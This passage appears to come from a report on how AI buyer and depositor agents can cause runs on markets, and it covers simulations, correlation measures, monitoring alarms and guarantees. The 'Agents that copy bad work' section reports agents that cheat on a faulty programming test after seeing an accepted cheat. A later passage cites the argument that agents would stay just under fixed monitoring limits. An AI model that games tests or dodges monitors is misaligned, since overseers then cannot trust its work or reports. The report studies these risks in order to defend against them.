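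The cause is the hot stove effect. Denrell and March named it in 2001 after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

In a fund at 0.80, if everyone stays, staying pays 1.6 units on average and redeeming pays one. A learner that has correctly estimated the value of staying at 1.6 lowers that estimate by 10% after each default. Five defaults in a row bring it down to 1.44, 1.30, 1.17, 1.05 and finally 0.94, so redeeming now looks better. Such a streak happens about once in 3,000 attempts, so a human saver would rarely see one, but an algorithm that trains on hundreds of thousands of plays would see many.

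From then on, the learner redeems and stops seeing what staying would have paid. If it has undervalued staying, it can correct that only through random tries, which become rarer. A learner that overvalues staying keeps staying, so it gets new evidence that corrects its estimate. Over time, the learners' errors therefore lean toward undervaluing staying. A default also hits everyone who stayed, so the learners' estimates fall together, and each one that leaves reduces the payoff for the rest.

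Three further tests fit this explanation. When investors got back 0.75 units in a default instead of nothing, the point at which they stopped redeeming fell by about 0.20. Learners that gave less weight to the latest payoff took longer to abandon a good fund. When the fund could run out of money while paying redemptions, the learners redeemed even from funds with fundamentals as high as 0.95, because those who waited lost everything if it ran out, while those who redeemed had a chance of being paid first.

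Most agents that buy and sell for a principal are built on language models, but they could develop the same habit. An agent that remembers bad trades, or scores its suppliers by recent results, may drop a good supplier after a run of bad luck. If it never buys from that supplier again, it can't discover its mistake.

### Investors that reason

For the second kind of investor, Anand and colleagues used DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning. They queried it separately for each of the thirty active investors, with its randomness setting at zero, and repeated the exercise three times. Each investor made one decision.

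The AI investors all redeemed when the fund was weak and all stayed when it was strong. Default risk made almost no difference, because they calculated average payoffs and had no past losses to remember. When the fund was between weak and strong, copies of the model made different predictions about what the others would do, and some redeemed while others stayed.

The investors made different choices because they disagreed about how many others would redeem, not because they got the arithmetic wrong. With fundamentals at 0.55, an investor should redeem if it expects more than 13.3 others to do so, and the threshold in the models' reasoning averaged 13.6. Investors stayed if they expected everyone to settle on staying because that pays best for the whole group. Those that expected everyone to play safe, gave equal odds to both actions, or planned for the worst case all redeemed. Anand and colleagues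 used another language model to sort the reasoning into these categories, so the labels are that model's interpretation.

When each investor received its own private, slightly inaccurate reading of the fundamentals, all thirty concluded that the others would redeem if their readings fell below some cut-off. In one round, with fundamentals at 0.55 and readings off by up to 0.05, sixteen redeemed and fourteen stayed because their readings fell on different sides of the cut-off. The formula predicts about 22 redemptions on average, somewhat more than in this round. Across the full range of fundamentals, redemptions closely matched the formula's predictions.

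The prompt in this version explained exactly how the readings arose, including the range of the errors. This made the decision close to a textbook exercise, and some of the models identified it as a global game. A buyer agent that detects a late delivery gets no such explanation. Anand and colleagues expect more disagreement when the prompt omits the explanation, so private information may align real agents less well than it did here.

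When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and money and asked for a choice between "Action A" and "Action B", fewer investors chose the equivalent of redeeming. A version that told the story in dollars, without a formula, gave much the same results as the original. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback makes models more cautious when a question is clearly about money.

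### Depositors in March 2023

Rajan and Ruaño studied how fear spreads from one bank to another through social media. They modelled Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic Bank and a safer regional bank, with fifty depositors each. In every round, GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, decided whether each depositor withdrew and what that depositor posted for its neighbours to read.

In one full run with the language model, Silicon Valley Bank failed after losing 30% of its deposits and First Republic after losing 40%, while the regional bank lost 6% and survived. That is the right order, but the design helped produce it. Part of the stress at the first two banks was scripted, and each bank counted as failed once its withdrawals passed a preset share of deposits (25% for Silicon Valley Bank and 35% for First Republic).

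The prompt also told depositors when to withdraw, listing a high or rising chance of default, worried neighbours and many withdrawals in the previous round as reasons. A model that follows these instructions will join a run regardless of what it would have expected on its own, so the simulation is weak evidence about agents' own judgment.

Rajan and Ruaño report that 81.3% of uninsured depositors and 34.5% of insured depositors withdrew. Any mix of these two groups would have an overall withdrawal rate of at least 34.5%, but two of the three banks had lower rates, so the group figures and the bank figures must measure different things.

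The larger set of 4,900 simulated runs is more useful to an operator because it separates the ways fear can spread. With no link between the banks, First Republic never failed. When some customers held accounts at both banks, it failed in 20% of runs. When depositors could only read posts from others at their own bank, it failed in 5%. With both together it failed in 65%, so testing one channel at a time would have missed most of the danger. Adding a direct spillover of bad news from Silicon Valley Bank raised the failure rate to 85%. Each figure rests on only twenty runs, but the differences are large.

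The main patterns persisted when Rajan and Ruaño replaced the language model with a simple formula for fear. In their simulation, the connections between depositors therefore matter more than whether a language model or a formula makes each decision.

They also compared GPT-4.1 mini with people who had played a bank-run game in a laboratory. As the risk rose, both the model and the people moved towards the safer bank, but the model's choices varied less. A market full of copies of one model may lack some of the variety that keeps people from all moving at once.

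### Simulations at central banks

Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April that the Bank of England was running simulations of the risks AI poses to the financial system. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee that tests would focus on whether herding by AI agents could make a sell-off worse.

*Project Logos* (2026), announced in June, is a joint effort by the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It places language-model agents in a simulated financial market, where central banks can observe them acting as portfolio managers.

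Both projects could show whether agents trade alike, but not necessarily how they behave in a run. Refunds are dangerous because each agent has more reason to claim one when others do, and ordinary trading lacks this strategic complementarity. An operator worried mainly about prepaid balances would still need its own test.

### Why the results disagree

| | Fu and colleagues (bank run) | Anand and colleagues (language models) | Rajan and Ruaño |
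|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per agent | Up to 12 rounds | One | Up to 50 rounds |
| What an agent sees of the others | Share withdrawn last round | Nothing | Share withdrawn last round, and neighbours' posts |
| Guidance in the prompt | One warning about heavy withdrawals | Payoffs only | A list of reasons to withdraw or stay |
| Models | Seven, one per episode | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
| Repeats | Five per model | Three | One full run in the tables |

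The headline results of the first two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Fu and colleagues deliberately chose a bank that would survive if depositors stayed and could fail if they did not. That puts it in the middle range, where Anand and colleagues' investors also disagreed. The 77% is a failure rate for banks in that range, so it is weak evidence of how often a typical business would face a run.

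The number of rounds explains much of the remaining gap. An investor decides only once, but a depositor who stays has to decide again each round, and nobody who leaves comes back, so even small chances of withdrawing add up. Suppose every depositor holds one unit and states the same chance of withdrawing each round, without reacting to anyone else. If that chance is 5%, at least nine of the fifteen depositors will leave within twelve rounds in about 20% of episodes. The share of episodes rises to 55% if the chance is 7%, and to 90% if it is 10%.

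A depositor that gives a 10% chance of withdrawing probably intends to stay. But fifteen such depositors will almost always cause the bank to fail, and they could not have allowed for this because the prompt did not say how many rounds the game would last. Most of the models gave much higher probabilities, and the average rose towards 53% during the baseline episodes, so asking for a probability does not explain the whole result. It does, however, make mild caution almost as damaging as panic. As a further check, Fu and colleagues suggest a version in which agents choose directly whether to withdraw.

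Visible withdrawals add to the pressure on other depositors to withdraw. In the games with several rounds, agents saw how much money had been taken out and could react to it. Fu and colleagues also warned in the prompt that heavy earlier redemptions "may indicate elevated risk". Earlier withdrawals do weaken the bank, but depositors could already see its cash and assets. The warning may have led some models to treat withdrawals as a sign of worse problems than those figures showed.

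Two of the teams also asked the model to simulate a depositor rather than make its own decision. Fu and colleagues told the model that it was "simulating the behavior of a single depositor", and Rajan and Ruaño added that this was happening during a possible bank run. A model trained on many accounts of bank runs may produce a panicking depositor because it predicts that a person would panic. Anand and colleagues told each investor to maximise its own return, which is closer to what a principal would want from an agent.

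Each of these experiments used only one kind of agent. That makes it easier to attribute a result to a model, but a real market will contain a mixture, and a few agents that are slow or quick to lose trust could change the outcome for everyone. Anand and colleagues leave mixed populations to future research.

The results may also depend on how Fu and colleagues accessed and configured the models. They reached the two OpenAI models and Claude through a relay, a third-party service that passes requests on to the developer. A relay could alter a prompt or substitute a cheaper model without the researchers noticing. All three models lost every bank-run episode, but so did GLM, which the researchers reached directly through its developer, so the relay is unlikely to be the whole explanation. DeepSeek, the only model to save the bank every time, ran at low reasoning effort because at high effort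 it kept exceeding the limit on answer length. It is not known whether DeepSeek would do as well with more reasoning.

Finally, no principal stood to lose money in any of these tests. An agent with a real budget and real instructions, perhaps including a rule to ask before moving large sums, might act more slowly or cautiously. The experiments show that capable models can abandon a bank that could have paid them all, but not how often agents in a real market would do so.

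### Testing one agent at a time

An operator can avoid many of these problems by building its test in stages. For the broker, the first stage puts one real buyer agent among fourteen simple scripts and uses the single-decision version of the game.

The tester first tells the agent how many of the scripts will ask for refunds. The agent should stay if the number is eight or fewer and leave if it is nine or more. An agent that gets this wrong has misunderstood the rules or the arithmetic. The tester then hides the number. If an agent that passed the first part now leaves, it is probably because it expects too many others to leave.

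The operator can ask the agent for its estimate, but the question may make the agent worry or invent a justification after the fact. Anand and colleagues took the estimates from the agents' written reasoning to avoid invented justifications. Asking in only half the trials would show whether the question changes the agent's decision.

The agent should also face a broker that can always pay everyone and one that is insolvent from the start. Without the insolvent broker, an agent that never asks for a refund would look stable in every test, even though it would leave its principal's money with a business that is bound to fail.

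### Filling the market

In the next stage, real agents fill all fifteen seats. The operator should run the same market with a single decision and with several rounds, each with and without a display of recent refunds. If the broker fails only when agents can see the refunds, they are probably reacting to one another. If it also fails without the display, small doubts may be adding up over the rounds, or the agents may have expected a run from the beginning.

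Test agents should choose directly whether to leave, unless agents in the real market leave by lottery. They should have as much time between decisions as agents in the real market, and know as much about how long the term will last.

**Mixed populations.** The test starts with the market's current mix of agents, including simple scripts and agents whose principals rarely let them withdraw. The share of each model is then increased in turn until the broker fails. For example, if one model always leaves and another always stays, the broker survives when eight of the 15 buyers use the first model but fails when nine do, whatever the other six buyers do. A market could cross that threshold in a week if a popular assistant switched to a new model.

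To test the effect of memory, agents that remember past trades should play a series of markets in which a broker occasionally fails for good reasons, and then meet a healthy broker. If they flee the healthy broker more often than agents without those memories do, the operator has found a hot stove effect.

**News.** The operator can announce several kinds of news and compare the responses:

- a true report that the broker has lost a large contract;
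- a false rumour, with a correction one round later;
- the failure of a different broker with similar contracts;
- something irrelevant, such as a change of logo.

In some trials, some agents should receive the news later than others, so that they can see withdrawals before they know the cause. Rajan and Ruaño's results are a reason to test news, shared customers and messages between agents together as well as separately.

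Forcing some buyers to leave is a cleaner test of whether departures spread. The experimenter removes three buyers in the first round, the most that the broker's refund limit allows, and tells the others that the three left for reasons of their own. The broker can survive losing another five. The number of buyers who then leave shows how close the market comes to a run after a harmless loss of customers.

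**Wording.** The main test should use the instructions that principals actually give their agents. The operator should then vary those instructions while keeping the rules and payoffs the same: remove any warnings, add a reassuring sentence, replace financial terms with neutral ones, and ask for the same decision in different words. If one sentence decides whether the broker survives, the market depends on wording that the operator does not control.

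Throughout, the operator should connect to each model the way its customers do, and record the exact version, the reasoning effort and any service in between. The operator also needs a rule for answers that the test software cannot read. Fu and colleagues count an unreadable probability as zero, and Rajan and Ruaño treat an invalid answer as a decision to stay. Both methods make a malfunctioning agent look calm, so reporting these cases separately is safer.

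### How many episodes, and what counts as a pass

Each episode counts as one observation of whether a market fails, even if fifteen agents trade in it, because those agents watch each other.

Even if the broker survives every episode, the operator can rule out only fairly high failure rates. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%, the operator needs 29 episodes without a failure. It needs 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. With fifteen agents and up to twelve rounds, 299 episodes take as many as 54,000 calls to a model. An operator could run 29 episodes of every combination of news, wording and population, then run 299 of each combination that came closest to failing.

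Reliably detecting that a design change has cut the failure rate from 20% to 10% takes about 200 episodes with each design.

The operator should set the pass criteria before seeing any results. Otherwise it is too easy to dismiss a failed combination as unrealistic. The numbers below are examples, and a market that holds more of other people's money would need stricter ones.

| Situation | What the operator wants to see | Example of a pass |
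|---|---|---|
| Broker can pay everyone in all circumstances | Buyers stay | No more than one refund request per episode, in 59 episodes |
| Broker is insolvent from the start | Buyers leave | At least fourteen of fifteen ask for refunds in the first round, in 59 episodes |
| Broker is solvent but illiquid, with no news | Broker survives | No failure in 299 episodes |
| Same broker, with a false rumour or irrelevant news | Broker survives | No failure in 299 episodes |
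| Same broker, after three forced departures | No more than five others follow | No failure in 299 episodes |
| Any of these, with different wording | The same result | The same limits for every wording |

The operator should also check how close each episode came to failure. If seven or eight buyers leave in many of the passing episodes, the broker has survived mostly by luck.

Judging by the results of Fu and colleagues, most current models would fail the third row by a wide margin. Failing would not necessarily make them bad agents, and a buyer retrained to stay could lose its principal's money if the others leave. It may be better to change what the broker promises, or how it pays refunds, and then test the same agents again.

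### What a pass would not show

If a test finds no problem, that result applies only to the models, instructions and proportions tested. A developer can update a model overnight, and a new assistant can replace a large share of the agents within weeks. The operator would have to repeat the test after either change.

Even after 299 episodes without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 1% per episode. At a 1% rate, a market that went through a comparable scare every week would have about a 40% chance of at least one failure within a year.

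The test also assumes that the operator has described the broker correctly. If the broker has hidden debts, the agents may behave as they did in the test and still lose their money. A market with thousands of agents may not behave like one with fifteen, and a real crisis may involve a kind of news that nobody thought to include in the test.

The test also does not cover the people the agents act for. A principal who reads an alarming headline can order an agent to withdraw at once, even if the agent behaved calmly in the simulation. If enough principals do this on the same afternoon, their orders will cause a run on the broker.

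## Measuring how far agents act together and spotting a run early

Agents in a market keep changing after any test, so an operator also has to watch the live market. Before trouble starts, the operator can measure how closely the agents' decisions move together. It also needs to notice quickly when holders start leaving.

### Three reasons to move at once

Suppose nine of the broker's fifteen buyers ask for refunds in the same minute. They may run on the same AI model and have reached the same conclusion. They may run on different models but have read the same news. Or each may follow a preset rule, such as "withdraw if the broker's cash falls below one unit", in which case no model made a decision. The cause matters because switching some buyers to another model does nothing about a shared rule.

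Raw decisions exaggerate how far agents act together because they run on the same model, since competent agents should all leave a broker that is really failing. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios, estimated how each model responded to the gap between price and true value, subtracted that response, and correlated the remainders between models. Even the average of a very large group of such models would keep about half the variance of a single model. More capable models were more alike. Two models from the same provider were not significantly more alike than two from different providers, although 21 pairs are too few to rule out a modest difference. An operator can copy the method by showing each model the same set of imaginary brokers and subtracting the response that each broker's condition justifies.

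Agents can act together because they read the same data. Ross and colleagues also let the models trade in a simulated market. With neutral commentary, every order pushed the price towards its true value. When all the traders read the same eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, pricing errors reached five to seven times their baseline level. To measure the effect of shared data, a tester can delay a news feed by a few minutes for some agents, chosen at random, and see whether those agents also withdraw later than the rest.

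Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated agents that all followed the same rule, selling their shares after a 3% loss. In 400 of 450 trials, the price fell by more than half, because the first sales pushed other agents past the same limit. Operators can ask principals for their agents' limits, or look for withdrawals that bunch at one balance or rating. Logging agents' recommendations as well as their actions also helps, because agents with similar recommendations can differ sharply in how fast and on what scale they act on them (*AI Agents in Financial Markets*, 2026).

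### The effective number of decision-makers

A single figure can sum up how much the agents' decisions overlap. If *N* agents have an average correlation of ρ between each pair, the effective number of independent decision-makers is:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

This is the number of fully independent agents whose average decision would vary as much as the real group's.

| Average correlation | Effective number, 15 buyers | Effective number, 1,000 buyers |
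|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so once decisions are correlated, adding more agents barely helps.

Suppose each of the broker's fifteen buyers has a 20% chance of leaving this month, independently of the others. The broker becomes insolvent if nine or more leave, and the chance of that is below 0.1%. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that all fifteen follow one shared signal, and so leave or stay together. Each buyer is still 20% likely to leave, and the correlation between any two buyers is 0.3, but the chance of losing at least nine rises to about 6%.

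Real models can be this similar. Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the number above about 2.6. These were errors on language questions, so the figures for decisions to withdraw could be quite different.

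A correlation averaged over quiet months can also mislead, because agents may act almost independently on ordinary days but together in a crisis. An operator should therefore calculate the correlation separately for stressful days or simulated crises.

### A simulation in which more AI providers did not help

Regulators often warn about reliance on a few AI models. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these warnings, including one from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, about concentration among AI model and cloud providers. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Saurabh Kohli (2026) tested this concern in a simulation of AI agents that manage clients' savings.

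Each agent uses one of five AI providers to form views on 20 large American shares. It updates its portfolio when its client starts a conversation, which clients do more often after big market moves. Every agent also runs an automatic risk check each day. Half of the agents cut their holdings when prices become volatile, and 30% halve their holdings when the client has lost more than 15%. The agents' trades move prices, but doubling the backlog of orders less than doubles the price change. In the baseline, agents manage 5% of the market.

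Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in an agent's views reflects its own client. Of the rest, 48% is common to all AI models, a figure based on the work of Ross and colleagues, and 52% is specific to the provider. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, so two random agents share a provider 66% of the time. The correlation between their views is therefore 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or about 0.49. That gives an effective number of independent agents of about 2.0, even with millions of clients. Spreading clients evenly over very many providers would raise it only to 3.5.

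The small number of independent views did not produce violent market-wide selling. Kohli measured extreme selling as the five-day fall in the share index that agents cause in the worst 1% of cases. It grew from 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market to 2.16% when they managed 15%, but it did not grow when fewer providers served them. An agent that rates one share poorly usually buys another, so shared views mostly move money around within the market. The whole market falls when agents cut all their holdings together, which the automatic rules make them do. Agents that checked continuously and traded at once caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much extreme selling as a traditional automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed clients monthly on staggered dates.

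| Change to the simulated market | Effect on extreme selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant one | No measurable change |
| More personalised views | 3–6% more |
| Strong random noise added to each agent's views | 12% more |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% less |
| A cap on agents' daily trading once it passes a limit | 35% less |
| Different rule settings for different agents | 52% less |
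| The last three together | 63% less |

The combined measures had no measurable cost to clients. The cap applied on 14.6% of days when used alone but only 0.7% when combined with the other two, because agents that sell at different times rarely reach the limit. Varied settings worked best against rules triggered by volatility, and slower trading against those triggered by losses.

Concentration did matter when a single provider made a mistake. Kohli fed false bad news to all the agents of one provider. The market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents, but by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. If the false news reached every provider, the damage was about the same however many there were. The simulation therefore supports warnings about dependence on a few models as they apply to faults and attacks at a single provider, but not as an explanation of market-wide selling.

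Some of the model's simplifications could change the results. Its agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and no other investors strategically buy cheap shares or sell ahead of them. Kohli had no data on real trading by such agents, since little exists yet, and chose the fraction of the market they manage as a scenario. The finding about providers depends partly on how the model assumes trades move prices. When agents held strong views, more independent views increased extreme selling, but this effect largely disappeared when price moves were proportional to orders.

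The result needs even more care when applied to runs, because the broker resembles a single share more than the whole market. Buyers that lose faith in it can take their money to another broker. In Kohli's model, stronger shared views increased sharp moves in individual shares from 3.90% to 4.85%, but extreme market-wide selling stayed about the same. More providers reduced the crowding into and out of particular shares by only about 5%, while more personalised views reduced it by 15%. An operator who wants to protect one broker should still measure how alike the buyers' models are, but should not expect adding a second provider to help much.

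It is also unclear how strongly language models follow a crowd. According to Ren and colleagues, Federal Reserve experiments found that the models herded less than people did, while another study found that they largely copied analysts' ratings shown to them. Nobody has settled which behaviour is more common in live markets.

### Buyers that all chase the lowest price

Agents can destabilise a market without any loss of trust. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes a hypothetical scenario in a market with a few competing sellers, such as insurance or energy. One seller lowers its price slightly, and many buyer agents switch to it. The surge in demand leads that seller to raise its price, so the agents all switch to the next cheapest seller, which then raises its price too.

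Suppose 100 buyers choose each week between two suppliers, and each supplier charges 10 plus 0.04 for every customer it had the week before. If all the buyers start with the first supplier, it charges 14 and the second charges 10. They all move, the prices swap, and they all move back. If only ten buyers can switch each week, each supplier has 50 customers after five weeks, both charge 12, and the switching stops.

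Reid and colleagues suggest delaying transactions and monitoring how much agents switch across the whole market. A delay gives people time to respond, but if it is the same for every agent, the agents will still move together, only later. Staggering the dates when agents review their suppliers would break the cycle, much as varied rule settings did in Kohli's simulation.

The cycle differs from a run because a buyer does worse when others make the same move. It can still cause a run if a supplier loses all its customers for a week and can't pay its debts without that income. It can also set off a false alarm, because bargain hunting looks a lot like distrust on a chart of cancelled orders.

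### Agents that copy bad work

Observation can change how well agents do their own work, as well as what they believe about others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by cheating. It was instructed not to cheat and to report any task that could not be completed.

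In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one in the record still cheated, perhaps because a rejected cheat still shows an agent how to pass the test.

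Vaid then arranged agents in networks of 256. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with no mark showing whether it had been accepted. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted. In another experiment, after a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated if the record marked it as accepted.

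Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the effect and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat.

Still, the results weaken the idea that an agent's soundness is a fixed property that a test can certify. Suppose several seller agents can see each other's deliveries, and an automatic check accepts a shoddy one. If they behave like Vaid's agents, sellers that did honest work when tested alone may soon deliver shoddy work too. Buyers would then be right to leave, and an operator watching only for panic would misread the cause. Checking a sample of deliveries by hand, especially those that passed the automatic check, could catch the first shoddy one before other sellers copy it.

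### Four signs that holders are leaving

Kohli's simulation suggests watching what agents do together more closely than who built their models. Across 240 simulated economies, an index based on agents' total trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices predicted over half the variation in later extreme selling, while the concentration of AI providers predicted none of it. For promises that agents could all rush to redeem at once, an operator can track four figures.

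Withdrawal speed should be measured in refund requests rather than refunds paid, because a limit on refunds can hide a long queue. Comparing that speed with the number of refunds the other party can still pay shows how long the operator has to act. If the broker has paid three refunds and a new request arrives every ten minutes, the sixth request from now will make it insolvent, so the operator has about an hour.

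To measure how much credit sellers are refusing to renew, the operator should divide the amount refused by the amount that came due, not by all the credit outstanding. Suppose a buyer agent owes equal sums to twenty sellers, four of the bills fall due today, and three of those four sellers refuse to extend more credit. The refusal rate is 75% of the credit that could be withdrawn today, but dividing by all outstanding credit would put it at only 15%.

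A **cancelled delegation** is a permission to buy from an agent or pass work to it that another agent has withdrawn. There is a parallel on some blockchains, where coin owners delegate their coins to companies called validators, which charge a commission. *Does Delegation Deliver?* (2026) reports that after a validator raised its commission, the chance that its delegated coins would grow in the next accounting period fell by 20 percentage points. The chance that its number of delegators would grow fell by 14 points at first and by 23 points after twenty periods. The money responded sooner than the number of delegators, so an operator should track the value of cancelled delegations as well as their number.

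To find out why agents are leaving, the operator should compare those that leave with those that stay. If six of the fifteen buyers use one AI model and all six are among the first nine to leave, the model is a likely cause. Exits that follow minutes after an update to a data feed suggest shared news, and exits at the same balance suggest a shared rule. If none of these patterns appears, the agents may have learned something true about the other party, or may be reacting to each other. The operator should also account for the size of each agent's balance, because one large holder can withdraw more than a dozen small holders combined.

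Technical records can add to these figures. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for agents to report their condition, gives the example of an agent that reports itself healthy while its partners repeatedly get no answer. It also recommends raising an alert when a monitoring program goes silent, because the agents it watches are then unsupervised.

### Who can see the data

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
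|---|---|---|
| Principal | Its own agent's balances, instructions and decisions | What other agents are about to do |
| Marketplace operator | Orders, refund requests and cancellations on its own market | Debts elsewhere, and the model behind each agent |
| Wallet platform or bank | Money leaving its customers' accounts | Why it is leaving |
| AI developer | Requests to its own models | Most balances, and rules that run outside the model |
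| Anyone | Transfers on a public blockchain | Unpaid bills and refused credit |

No row covers everything an operator needs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem in the supply of AI, where nobody between the developer and the final user has a complete picture. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market, or that applied the standard measures of herding to live agents.

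Platforms could share totals without revealing their clients' trades. Kohli proposes that each platform put every client's net trade on a common scale and add them up. The platforms then combine their sums by a cryptographic method that reveals only the grand total, with a little random noise added. The effective number equals *N*² divided by the average squared total, where *N* is the number of clients. For fifteen clients acting independently, the average squared total is 15, so the effective number is 15. If the average squared total is 78, the effective number is 225/78, or 2.9. In simulations with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the estimate was typically off by 0.2%. The method assumes that platforms run the protocol correctly, and it cannot identify the cause of the correlation. In a small market, hiding individual clients may require so much noise that the estimate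 becomes useless.

### When to raise an alarm

A sensitive alarm gives more time to respond but goes off more often when there is no run. Suppose each of the broker's fifteen buyers has a 2% chance each day of asking for a refund for harmless reasons, and new buyers replace those who leave.

| Requests in a day that trigger the alarm | False alarms | Further refunds the broker can still pay |
|---|---|---|
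| 1 | 95 a year | 7 |
| 2 | 13 a year | 6 |
| 3 | About one a year | 5 |
| 4 | One in 15 years | 4 |

A limit of three looks sensible, but if real runs happen once a decade, it will still raise about eleven false alarms for every real run. The first response should therefore cause little disruption, such as checking the broker's cash and asking those who left why. Drastic steps such as a halt need stronger evidence. The table's figures also hold only if harmless requests are independent. If several buyers pay their own bills on the same day of the month, the operator needs a higher limit on that day.

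Wang and Saxena measured the same trade-off for an automatic freeze on trading in their simulated market. With the limit set at three times the normal variation in price, 400 agents triggered an average of 0.6 false halts per calm hour. At five times, they triggered 0.2. Even at this higher limit, the freeze and limits on losses together kept crashes within 1.5 percentage points of the level without agents. These figures are for one of the three models tested, and another caused more false halts because it traded more.

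Warnings can come weeks ahead in some markets. *DeXposure-Claw* (2026) tested a monitor for decentralised finance (lending and trading programs that run on blockchains). On past data, the monitor gave warnings four weeks before USDC's fall in March 2023 and five weeks before the 2022 collapses of the Terra stablecoin and the FTX exchange. Between 55% and 100% of its alerts were correct, but they covered less than 1% of what it should have flagged. A monitor that always flags something will often have raised an alert before any given crisis, so its lead times alone are weak evidence.

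Agents may also learn where the limits are. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that advanced agents would keep just below a fixed limit, for example by slowing a burst of transactions, and therefore recommends hidden, changing triggers. Reid and colleagues also want triggers kept secret. Secrecy is easy to defend for an alarm that only starts an inquiry, but harder for one that blocks people's money, because holders who suspect a hidden limit have a reason to leave before anyone reaches it.

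### When the warning causes the run

Every agent reads a public warning at the same time, so the warning can be the cue for all of them to leave. The run on Silicon Valley Bank began the day after the bank announced its losses. The broker's buyers should leave once they think its chance of failure is above about 39%, and a warning from the operator could easily raise their estimate past that point, even if the broker was sound until then.

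AI agents may react strongly to weak evidence. Wang and Saxena showed three language models a single unsourced headline saying that regulators were investigating a company. Two of the models sold in every case and the third in 77% of cases, and they nearly always sold their whole holding. The headline caused a crash of at least 5% in 2% of simulations with 100 agents of one model, 92% with 200, and all simulations with 300 or more. An operator's warning would carry more authority than that headline.

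Silence also does harm if the broker is insolvent, because each hour of secrecy lets those who leave early take money from those who stay, and new buyers may pay in. Quietly telling a few large holders would be worse, because they would get out first at everyone else's expense.

The operator can reduce the danger by deciding in advance what it will publish and when. If it releases the same figures for every broker each morning, no broker stands out merely because the operator has mentioned it. When an alarm goes off between releases, the operator should first go through the broker's books with the broker. If the broker could repay everyone even after a forced sale, publishing the evidence should calm its buyers. If the broker is insolvent, the operator should stop refunds before announcing the problem, so the remaining money can be shared fairly.

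When a broker will survive only if its buyers stay, an accurate statement should come with money or a commitment that makes it safe for them to stay.

Warnings about bad work carry less of this risk. The notices in Vaid's experiments named the faulty test and the rule against cheating, and they sharply reduced copying unless the cheat had already been accepted in the record. An operator can likewise give early, detailed notice of a specific fault, such as a check that accepts bad deliveries. It should be more careful with a vague statement that a seller is "under review", which worries buyers without helping them know what to check.

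## Guarantees, emergency lending and commitments to stay

A buyer asks the broker for a refund because staying could cost it money if enough others leave. An outsider can remove that risk by promising to cover the loss, or by lending the broker the cash to pay refunds. The buyers can also reduce the risk if enough of them make binding commitments to stay.

### Why a good guarantee is rarely used

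Suppose a guarantor promises that every buyer will get back at least one unit, even if the broker fails. A buyer that stays now gets 1.114 units if the broker survives and one if it fails, while a buyer that leaves gets one. Staying is never worse, so a buyer no longer has to guess what the other fourteen will do. If all fifteen stay, the broker survives and the guarantor pays nothing.

Diamond and Dybvig made this argument for government deposit insurance in their 1983 paper. They also explained that governments are well placed to provide it because they can raise taxes, whereas a private insurer can promise only as much as its reserves will cover. If buyers suspect that the guarantor could run out of money, they start worrying again that others will get out before them.

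American history fits the theory. More than 9,000 banks failed in the four years before federal deposit insurance began in 1934, and only nine insured banks failed that year. Insurance doesn't account for the whole drop, because many of the weakest banks had already closed and the economy was recovering.

### A guarantee and a loan for the broker

The guarantor has to plan for a run that forces the broker to cancel every contract. Cancelling them would bring in 12.814 units. With its cash, the broker would then have 13.939 units to cover balances of 15, and the guarantor would pay the remaining 1.061 units, about 7% of balances. It would pay the same if only nine of the 15 buyers left, because the other six would share 4.939 units and the guarantee entitles them to six units.

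An emergency lender lends the broker cash so that the broker doesn't have to cancel any contracts. If all fifteen buyers leave, the broker needs 15 units and has 1.125, so the loan is 13.875 units. The contracts then run to full term and bring in 17.050 units, enough to repay the loan with up to 22% interest. Any buyer that stays gets the full 1.114 units whatever the others do.

The lender needs about thirteen times as much money as the guarantor, but gets it all back. It doesn't need the money all at once, because the broker's limit allows three full refunds per round. The lender would need 1.875 units in the first round and three in each of the next four. A guarantor with that much cash could likewise avoid the fire sale by paying the buyers and holding the contracts to the end.

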